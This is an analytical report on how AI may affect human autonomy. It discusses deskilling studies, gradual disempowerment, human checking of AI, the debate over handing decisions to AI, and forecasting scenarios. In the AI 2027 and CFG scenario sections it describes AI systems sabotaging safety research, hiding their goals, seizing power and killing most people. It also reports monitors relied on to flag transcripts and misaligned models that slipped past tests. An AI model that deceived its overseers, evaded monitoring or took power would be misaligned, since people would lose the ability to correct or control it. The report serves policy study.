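Experiments that take away the AI assistant measure skill, so they miss the autonomy that some people gain when an assistant replaces help from another person. For example, a blind man who uses an app to read his letters aloud no longer has to show his bank statements to a neighbour. If he were tested without the app, he would read print no better than before, even though the app gives him more control over his own affairs.

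Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which GPT-4 gave business advice to small business owners in Kenya. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while those with weaker businesses did worse. An adviser that is always available may help most when people can already judge which suggestions suit them, and people without professional advice often lack the experience to do so.

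*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped call-centre staff resolve 15 percent more problems. The staff also stayed faster during outages, when they worked without it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. In software, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) distinguishes work that AI speeds up from work that developers could not have done before. The second kind gives developers new options.

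*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor that prompted socioeconomically disadvantaged students to think about their strategies and was not allowed to give them answers. The study found that a mentor with these limits can help students manage their own learning.

### From months to decades

None of these results can simply be multiplied to cover a working life. If every session of about 15 minutes widened the gap by 0.20 standard deviations, as in the second fraction experiment, a year of 250 working days would widen it by 50, which is meaningless. At some point the losses must level off. Suppose each session adds a gap *e*, and a share *k* of the existing gap remains when the next session begins. The gap after many sessions approaches:

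*e* ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *e* is 0.20, the gap settles at 0.4 when half of it remains each time, and at 2.0 when nine tenths remain. The first would be a modest handicap, while the second would put the average AI user below about 98 percent of people who work without AI. Liu and colleagues measured only one session, so their experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Longer studies narrow the range only slightly. Barcaui found a loss after 45 days, and the Norwegian doctors showed none after months of use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many studies, found no significant link between the length of a study and the size of its effect. But university courses are too short to show the effects of 20 years of use. Nearly all the adults in these experiments also learned to read, calculate or program before they had a capable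 chatbot. People who grow up with one may never acquire some of the skills that today's users could lose.

People will also adapt, though not always in ways that protect their skills. Fan describes data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could answer, and their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Schools could respond with more supervised exams, to give students a reason to practise without AI again. Employers that judge staff only by their output have much less reason to make them practise this way.

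Changes in AI products could increase or reduce users' autonomy. A company can add hints and safeguards without building a new model, as in GPT Tutor, but users give higher ratings to assistants that do more for them. A forecast for 2050 therefore has to include a guess about what schools, employers and regulators will demand, which experiments with today's chatbots can't measure.

Some losses of skill will not matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, and they don't count this as disempowerment. Colonoscopy is a harder case. Sánchez cites a trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. If using AI also cost doctors the 6 points that the Polish study found in their unaided work, patients as a group would still come out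 ahead as long as doctors used AI in at least 30 percent of colonoscopies:

6 ÷ (14.4 + 6) = 0.29

This combines results from different hospitals, and the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI. Even so, it shows that a loss of unaided skill can be worth accepting when the AI is good and usually available.

The same reasoning is less reassuring about the skills people need to supervise AI. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging, which programmers need to find errors in AI-written code. Better AI would make such errors rarer, but it would also give people less practice at catching them. Over decades, the value of this skill depends on whether people are still expected to overrule AI and whether anyone has kept teaching them how.

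## Arguments about human control in the long run

No experiment can show whether people will still overrule AI in 2100, so claims about control over the century rest on argument. Four arguments dominate the debate, and under several of them, one part of autonomy could rise while another falls.

| Argument | Control over particular decisions | Skill to decide unaided | Collective power over institutions |
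|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | May survive in private life | Loses economic value | Falls |
| People move to directing and checking AI | Stays with people | Checkers still need it | Stays with people |
| Handover of major decisions to AI | Falls for the largest decisions | Matters less | People give it up |
| Abundance widens choice | Rises | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |

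### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues set out the first argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling. Their case has four main premises:

- Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
- AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles.
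- Competition will push companies and governments to use the substitute.
- People will not use the power they still have to stop the process in time.

Companies pay workers, who spend their wages, so people's wants largely decide what companies produce. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink as a share of income. Companies may then earn more by selling chips and electricity to one another than by selling food and housing to people.

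Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated police would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

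Culture has always depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, which has somewhat limited how harmful a successful idea could be. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit a company, regardless of how they affect people. Losing human control in one area also makes it harder to keep in the others. Companies with most of the money can lobby for favourable laws, and a culture produced mostly by AI may lead voters to believe that they have lost nothing important.

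One objection is that people will still own the companies. Suppose people own 90 percent of all capital, and companies that nobody effectively controls hold the rest. Both earn 10 percent a year, but people spend 3 points of their return while the companies reinvest everything. After *n* years, the ratio of people's capital to the companies' capital is:

9 × (1.07 ÷ 1.10)^*n*

People's share falls to 69 percent after 50 years and 36 percent after 100, although their wealth grows by 7 percent every year. This happens only if the law lets companies keep profits out of their owners' reach, and shareholders can now vote to replace a board that tries to do so. Owning shares is therefore a good defence as long as courts enforce shareholders' rights, but it does little for people who have only their labour to sell.

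People who don't work can still vote. Pensioners supply little labour, yet governments in most rich democracies spend heavily on them. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that most workers expect to retire one day.

Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth helps autocratic governments stay in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found no general tendency for oil to produce autocracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens, but Norway still needs its people for almost everything except oil revenue.

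The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection when the paper came out. He doubted that people would lose power in this way if developers could make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. An honest and very capable AI adviser would warn people early that they were losing influence and suggest what to do about it. Yet good advice may not be enough when everyone has to act together. Advisers could correctly tell twenty governments that automating their armies endangers all of them, and that any government that refused alone would be in even more danger. Advice would solve this problem only if it also helped the governments reach and enforce an agreement.

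The weakest premise is that people will not act in time. They would start with nearly all the votes, property and legal authority, and a process that takes decades would give them many chances to use that power. The premise about substitution is stronger, at least if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a real pressure, but whether it ends human control depends on politics that nobody can forecast to 2100.

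The argument is mainly about collective power. People could still choose their own doctors, homes and partners long after their votes had stopped having much effect.

### Directing and checking AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, and they expect people to stay in charge of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power to change the world. A system gets power largely because people give it access to money, machines or other software. People can restrict that access, monitor the system and install automatic cut-offs without being as intelligent as it is, just as a crane operator can control a machine far stronger than he is.

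In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. They expect companies to pay for this work because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. They also want regulation to strengthen human control.

In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball describes how competition could have the opposite effect. Ball heads strategic futures at OpenAI but was giving his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than rivals that combine people with AI. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's.

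The disagreement is largely about when checking pays. A company gains from having a person check an AI's decision if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *q* the chance that the checker catches the mistake, *L* the company's loss from a mistake, and *c* the cost of the check. If one decision in 100 is wrong, the checker catches half the mistakes and each mistake costs $10,000, checking is worth up to $50 per decision. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, it is worth 50 cents, which buys very little of anyone's time.

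Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest premise is thus that good business will keep requiring human control. It holds when mistakes are frequent, visible and expensive for the company that makes them, as they are in surgery. It is weaker when AI becomes reliable, when mistakes take years to appear, or when the harm falls on other people. A law that makes companies liable for the harm they do raises *L*, so as AI improves, their conclusion depends more on the regulation they call for.

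AI companies provide an early test of these arguments. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish between doing AI research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. AI agents already do most of the research. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction, which is the kind of job Narayanan and Kapoor predicted people would have. Senior staff still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

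But AI is taking over the checking as well. Anthropic's figures, as Pistillo and colleagues report them, imply that AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and people read about 50. Reading so few does not prove that people have lost control, since financial auditors also read only a sample of a firm's records. But people depend on the monitors to choose what they read, so they would probably never see a problem the monitors missed.

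AI companies also face strong pressure to hand more decisions to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Removing the wait could make a session up to five times as fast, though the company as a whole would gain less because it runs many sessions at once. Pistillo and colleagues think the companies may soon let AI approve costly training runs and releases. AI companies are a poor guide to what hospitals or courts will do, because those institutions face stricter legal duties and can't test a decision by running it again.

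### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Companies that remove people from decisions one at a time may not intend to give up control. In late 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly about giving it up deliberately, which people in the industry call handover. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often called for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

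Supporters of handing control to AI argue that if it can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, people will die because others insisted on deciding for themselves. They give the example of self-driving cars, and say that people should drive much less once the cars are shown to be safer. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who goes much further. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity.

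The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't fully support the arguments that rely on it. Passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go, and everyone agrees that a crash is bad, so researchers can count crashes. Much of politics is about choosing goals, and a country can't use accident statistics to decide whether to spend more on its old people or its children.

The assumption that people could verify the AI's values is even weaker. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A government that has handed over control may also be unable to take it back if the tests were wrong.

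Teslo objects even to a successful handover. She asks when most of humanity would consent to it, and what democracy would mean in a society whose people live comfortably but no longer decide its direction. Alexander's supporters could answer that a benevolent AI would leave people any choices they valued. People would then have a great deal of control over their own lives, but would keep their remaining collective power only as long as the AI allowed it.

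Amodei also rejects handing control to AI. In his reply to Mills, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy. Autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies. Amodei doubts that claim, but says that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

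He distinguishes governing from automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and calls his view of task automation mixed. It can save many lives, but he would consider limits where it threatens jobs or lets AI build its successors faster than people can follow. Mills quotes him as saying in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" are ones "we really want to turn over" to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. Both statements fit his distinction if the cases are tasks, such as steering a car away from a crash.

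The distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern becomes harder to apply as the tasks add up. If a government lets AI assess one disability claim, and an official can overrule it, the AI is performing a task. But if AI assesses every claim, drafts the rules for assessing them and hears the appeals, it largely decides what the law means for disabled people, even though parliament never voted to give it that authority. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. Amodei's argument against AI government is strong, but it also depends on people noticing when a collection of tasks has become government.

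Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate process would start with the question of whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Amodei has suggested joint oversight by democratic governments, which would give the public some power over how companies use AI but would not answer the complaint about the decision to build it.

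OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that preserving human control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people's abilities grow. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

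To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is easy to calculate but is a doubtful measure of who has control, because it doesn't change when a thousand copies of a model work together or when a model gets access to a bank account.

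The proposal's weakest premise is that every leading developer would obey the limits. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman thinks companies must account for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. A limit that only one company observes would mostly change which company builds the more powerful system. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed a slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

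Enforcing limits could also take power away from the public. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of Ball's lecture, says he was willing to consider restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine objects that a few companies or officials would then control AI. Humans would still be in control, but most people might have no more say than if control had been handed to AI.

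Amodei and OpenAI both reject government by AI, sell products that automate more and more tasks, and accept some limits on AI that builds its own successors, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, also opposes handing control to AI. In an essay summarised by Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), he argues that technology should increase human autonomy, and that treating superintelligence as inevitable hides other choices about the future. Amodei accuses some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

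The blogger thezvi opposes handing control to AI, but he thinks very strong forces will push towards it once someone builds superintelligence, and that every known alternative looks worse in some way. He concludes that without a good plan, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence. That conclusion would be too strong if institutions could work out a plan as the technology develops, but they would have to do so before the systems became too powerful to restrain.

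### Abundance and wider choice

Amodei has also given one of the fullest accounts of how AI could increase autonomy. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* assumes that developers have made powerful AI safe. It describes cures for most physical and mental illnesses, rapid economic growth, and "biological and cognitive freedom", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even If We Win the AI Game, We Still Lose* summarises it. This freedom includes the ability to alter one's own body and brain.

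Illness, poverty and lack of knowledge limit people's autonomy by leaving them few options, even when nobody is trying to control them. A woman whose kidney disease ties her to a dialysis machine three days a week can't easily take a job at sea or move to a remote village. A cure wouldn't make her better at choosing, but it would give her those choices. In Prunkl's terms, she would gain agency because she would have more meaningful options.

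Capable assistants could also help people make decisions that now require an expensive professional. A tenant could find out whether his eviction is legal, and a small firm could compare loans as carefully as a bank does. Amodei's essay discusses AI that helps citizens find common ground and settle conflicts. If that worked, people would gain more control over collective decisions as well as their own.

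The case has four premises: AI will produce these advances, most people will have access to them, people will choose among the new options for their own reasons, and they will be able to keep what they gain. The last premise is the weakest, though its strength depends on the kind of gain. A man cured of an inherited disease stays cured even if the company that found the treatment later turns against him, but people can lose a monthly payment they live on if AI companies fund it, or an AI assistant they depend on for legal advice.

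Work now gives most people some claim on the economy that doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. Mills notes that Amodei's essay suggests a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. People could then have far more to spend than they do today, and more control over where they live and how they use their time. They would still have little collective power unless they could change the criteria.

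The Algorithmic Bridge accepts most of Amodei's optimistic predictions but worries about people's sense of who they are once AI can do everything better. This problem is more about purpose than choice, and people may solve it in different ways. Chess players still enjoy chess although computers beat them. Amodei said in his November reply that people will often prefer to do things themselves even when AI does them better. People can choose this freely only if they have enough income to live without selling what they produce, and some will also need training that employers no longer have a reason to provide.

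## Scenarios of the coming decades

Arguments about human control usually examine one pressure at a time, such as the falling value of labour. A scenario combines many developments in a dated account of one possible future. Many of its details will be wrong, but it can suggest which warning signs would come first, who could still act on them, and what powers they would need. An official couldn't learn this from a probability alone, such as a 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI by 2050.

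Scenario writers don't have to claim that the future they describe is likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, because the consequences would be severe.

Scenario writers have different aims, and readers who confuse these aims will draw the wrong conclusions. Some writers present a set of contrasting futures to cover the main uncertainties. Some tell one detailed story of what they expect to happen, and others describe the path they think people should take.

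### Five futures from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, developed contrasting scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. The nine include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is a year ahead of all others, and whether at least 20 countries or regions agree to binding limits on AI development.

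CFG treated each of the nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. One rule excludes an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in a world without automated AI research. This rule alone removes 2^7 = 128 combinations, because it fixes two answers and leaves seven free. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 experts from outside the AI industry.

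CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits | AI becomes a modest, useful tool, or freely available models fuel mass cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents that still need oversight | Digital workers drive growth but leave labour behind, or companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
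| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Progress continues under control, or competition resumes |
| Arms Race | The American and Chinese governments compete | War over Taiwan, or a lasting stand-off |
| Take-off | AI rapidly improves itself | AI systems try to consolidate power, or advanced AI spreads among many developers |

People's control over their lives varies widely across the scenarios. In the milder Plateau ending, progress is slow enough for most people to adapt, and doctors learn to cross-check AI recommendations. In Big AI, people use AI for most daily business, and society splits between those who see progress and those who feel they have lost agency.

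None of the nine questions concerns human autonomy, however, so autonomy appears only as a consequence of other developments. CFG also did not include rapid uptake or job losses as separate factors, because it thought they largely followed from AI's abilities and the other factors. The set therefore gives little attention to a future that many economists consider likely, in which AI becomes extremely capable but organisations take decades to make full use of it.

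CFG decided not to assign likelihoods, and readers can't infer any by counting the endings. For example, CFG left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said such worlds are not unlikely, but omitted them because misuse matters more for policy.

Some of these scenarios already look less plausible. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, but METR was reporting an acceleration then. CFG also estimated scores on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research that Epoch AI used to check forecasts for 2025. Its Take-off scenario has a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025, while its gradual scenarios climb from 0.75 in small steps. The actual score was 1.13, which favours the faster scenarios but doesn't show whether a fast one would end in war, agreement or a loss of control.

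Governments use similar sets of scenarios. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, updates a 2023 set and combines six uncertainties into five contrasting scenarios. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a simpler set for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Both sets stop at 2030, so they help with decisions about the next few years but are of little use for forecasting people's autonomy in 2050.

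### AI 2027: one path with two endings

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known detailed AI scenario, in April 2025. It draws on trends in computing and AI performance, comments from experts, and exercises in which people played governments and companies. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time, Romeo Dean contributed part-time, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

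In the story, AI makes software progress 50% faster by early 2026. A year later it has almost automated coding, and China steals a leading American company's model. AI systems then improve their successors so quickly that by December 2027 there is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task. Staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research. After someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

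If the committee votes to keep racing, people lose control about two years before most of them notice. The AI systems build successors that share their goals, advise governments and run a fast-growing robot economy. Officials may still have to approve decisions, but the AI systems hold the real power, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027.

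If the committee votes to slow down, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design. The new AI turns out to share its developers' goals, though they had too little time to verify this. People survive, but without broad self-government. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a later interview with Kokotajlo, describes the result as an irreversible concentration of power.

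The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They wrote the other to show what success might require, and because a single ending could have made them seem too confident. According to AXRP, they also tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than a few months, but they struggled to make it seem realistic because countries would have had to cooperate for much longer.

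AI 2027 relies less on mathematical forecasts than its appendices might suggest. Lifland, a co-author, says the team used its computing forecasts in the story early on, but finished its forecasts of when AI would automate research much later. By then, moving the main events by a year would have meant extensive rewriting. The later forecasts mostly explain the team's reasoning and only partly determined the plot.

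In early 2026 the authors graded their AI 2027 predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, but that measured progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 32 months after its publication. At 65 percent of that pace, superintelligence would arrive after 49 months, in spring 2029.

This is a respectable result for such specific forecasts, though the authors scored their own predictions. The first year was the easiest to forecast, since it mostly continued existing trends. A good score for 2025 can't confirm that AI systems will conceal their goals in 2027 or take over governments by 2030. After publication, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to about 2030, and the group then brought its dates forward again in November 2026.

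### AI 2040: a path its authors recommend

The AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and names its path Plan A. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

The agreement has four principles:

- Governments ban runaway cycles in which AI rapidly improves AI.
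- Developers publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.
- Each side can disable or destroy new computing centres if the deal collapses.

Neither government has to trust the other, because officials trace existing AI chips through sales records and electricity use, send them to monitored sites, and inspect each other's sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's account of the scenario, reports a forecast that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of the chips and a calculation that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

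In this scenario, AI matches or beats the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and governments stop it from advancing further while researchers work on making it safe. They also cap economic growth at one doubling a year. In the scenario's economic model, world output still grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, or 70 percent a year on average. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs.

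Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend. It starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. A 64-fold rise in two years is far more than the growth cap would allow for the economy as a whole, so the figure depends heavily on the price adjustment and the dividend's link to computing power.

People still decide a great deal in this future. They choose leaders, argue about policy and spend their dividend as they like. They decide how far AI should follow governments' orders and what values it should have. AI forecasters advise voters and politicians, which could improve their decisions if the advice is honest. But most people no longer have work they could withhold in protest, and their income depends on governments continuing to pay the dividend.

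Power is also unequal between countries. Astral Codex Ten describes governments other than those of the US and China as observers without a real vote, although they receive access to AI and a share of the wealth.

Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI shares human goals, governments hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Human leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear weapons, can refuse an order to launch them, and blocks coups. Alexander's reason for the handover is that people cause dangers such as nuclear war or a collapse of the deal, and AI with the final say could prevent them. However wisely the AI used this power, people would still lose collective power, because voters could no longer replace whoever has the final say over force.

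The people who proposed Plan A don't expect governments to adopt it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports their estimate that something like it has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

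Some readers of the scenario object that the plan relies too much on controlling large computing centres. One warns that researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case controlling the centres would achieve little. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan also slows research on algorithms, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Openness helps outsiders find dangers, but it would also spread a dangerous algorithm. The plan works best if advanced AI keeps needing enormous amounts of computing power.

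| | CFG's five scenarios | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cover the main uncertainties | Describe the authors' best guess | Recommend a path |
| Capability | From a plateau to AI that improves itself | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, superintelligence in 2040 |
| Diffusion | From gradual adoption to rapid change | Robot economy from 2028 | Most paid work automated by 2036–37 |
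| Who decides | Varies: users, companies, governments or AI | AI systems, or a small group of people | Human governments, with AI taking final control over force around 2040 |
| Horizon | About 2029 to 2032 | 2030 | 2040, with an epilogue about space |

None of these scenarios follows ordinary life to 2100. *AI 2040* comes closest, but after 2040 it relies on superintelligence to solve problems that it can't describe in detail.

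### Why detail makes a story less likely

Each detail that a writer adds can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all ten is:

0.9^10 = 0.35

The story will therefore probably fail somewhere, even though every step looks safe. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to 12 percent.

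People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although relations could also end without an invasion. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

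Multiplying the overall probabilities of a scenario's steps as if they were independent can make the scenario look much less likely than it is. If ten steps each have an overall chance of 90 percent, multiplying gives about 35 percent. But if the steps have a common cause, they could nearly always happen together, and the chance of all ten could be as high as 90 percent. Rapid AI progress, for example, could make theft of a model, government involvement and a race with China all more likely.

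Lifland accepts that the story's specific details are unlikely. He told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. They tried to pick the most likely answer on the most important points, such as whether AI would share human goals, and then had to fill in the rest. They gave the AI's particular goals only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. Whatever happens will also contain many details that nobody would have predicted.

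He adds that a writer can't solve the problem by choosing the most likely event every month. If each month has a 3 percent chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome for any particular month is that none occurs. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one is 67 percent:

1 − 0.97^36 = 0.67

A story without any surprises would thus be misleading as well. Vague statements are safer, but they give readers less to test or dispute.

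This is a good reason to write detailed stories, but not to treat one as a forecast. Judging the danger in *AI 2027* requires working out which steps its conclusion depends on. People could lose control without China stealing a model, for example, and AI could hold power without killing anyone. Because several routes lead to the same outcome, that outcome is more likely than any one story about it.

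The stories are also meant to persuade people, and they do. Lifland says that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and reaches more readers. This realism is useful if readers have been ignoring a real danger, but it can also make them overestimate the chance of the events they read about. Lifland noticed that some readers focused on the year 2027, and he was disappointed that other people wrote few good alternative scenarios. Several competing stories would make it easier to see which conclusions depend on one group's assumptions.

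### Choosing policies that work in many futures

People can choose a policy without agreeing on which future is most likely. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the distant future will bring. In this approach, which became known as robust decision making, analysts use computers to test a policy against a wide range of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. The revised policy often includes a plan to change course if particular warning signs appear.

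Analysts can measure robustness by regret, the difference between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there:

regret = best possible result in that future − the policy's result

They can then choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a government rates the results of three possible AI policies from 0 to 10. The ratings here are invented.

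| Policy | AI stalls | AI spreads slowly | AI takes off | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clearer evidence | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Build testing capacity and preserve human skills | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Impose strict limits now | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Waiting is best if AI stalls, and strict limits are best if it takes off. The middle policy is never more than two points worse than the best choice. A government that cared only about the worst result would choose strict limits, even though they would score well below the best choice in the other two futures. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, notes that judging policies by their worst result often leads to overly cautious choices.

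Probabilities still matter when a government tries to minimise regret. If AI could only stall or take off, waiting would have a better average result than the middle policy as long as the chance of take-off was below 40 percent. A government that had good reason to think the chance was 5 percent, but chose the middle policy to minimise regret, would pay for protection it probably didn't need. Minimising regret is most useful when experts disagree so much that no probability deserves much confidence.

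The answer also depends on which futures the analysts include. CFG's set has no futures in which powerful, freely available models do little harm. If a government tested a ban on such models against that set alone, the ban would look better than it should. Analysts therefore need to include futures in which their preferred policy would be a mistake.

Sarma and colleagues apply the approach to AI. They recommend that governments build the expertise to test AI systems, track their abilities and coordinate with other countries, because this would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Some policies suit only a particular timeline. Waiting to see how AI affects jobs, for example, makes sense only if job losses come slowly enough for governments to respond. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans based on long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several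 weeks by itself, or automates more than half of AI research.

Waiting for such signs works only if governments can respond quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining can take years to set up, so governments would need to prepare them before large job losses appear. But early regulation could favour large companies that can afford to comply, and money spent on a distant danger can't go towards present problems.

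Economists and organisations have begun to plan this way. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied scenarios with different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They consider policies that work across these scenarios especially valuable. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a two-day workshop with 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations. Participants started from two very different futures and worked back to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

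Robust choices are easier to find when protecting people's skills than when deciding who holds political power. A hospital can have its doctors work without AI for a few days each month, which does little harm if the AI stays reliable and could save lives if the AI fails. The handover of nuclear weapons in *AI 2040* has no comparable middle option. If people keep control of the weapons, a reckless leader could start a war, and if they hand control to an AI system whose goals they have misjudged, they may be unable to take it back.
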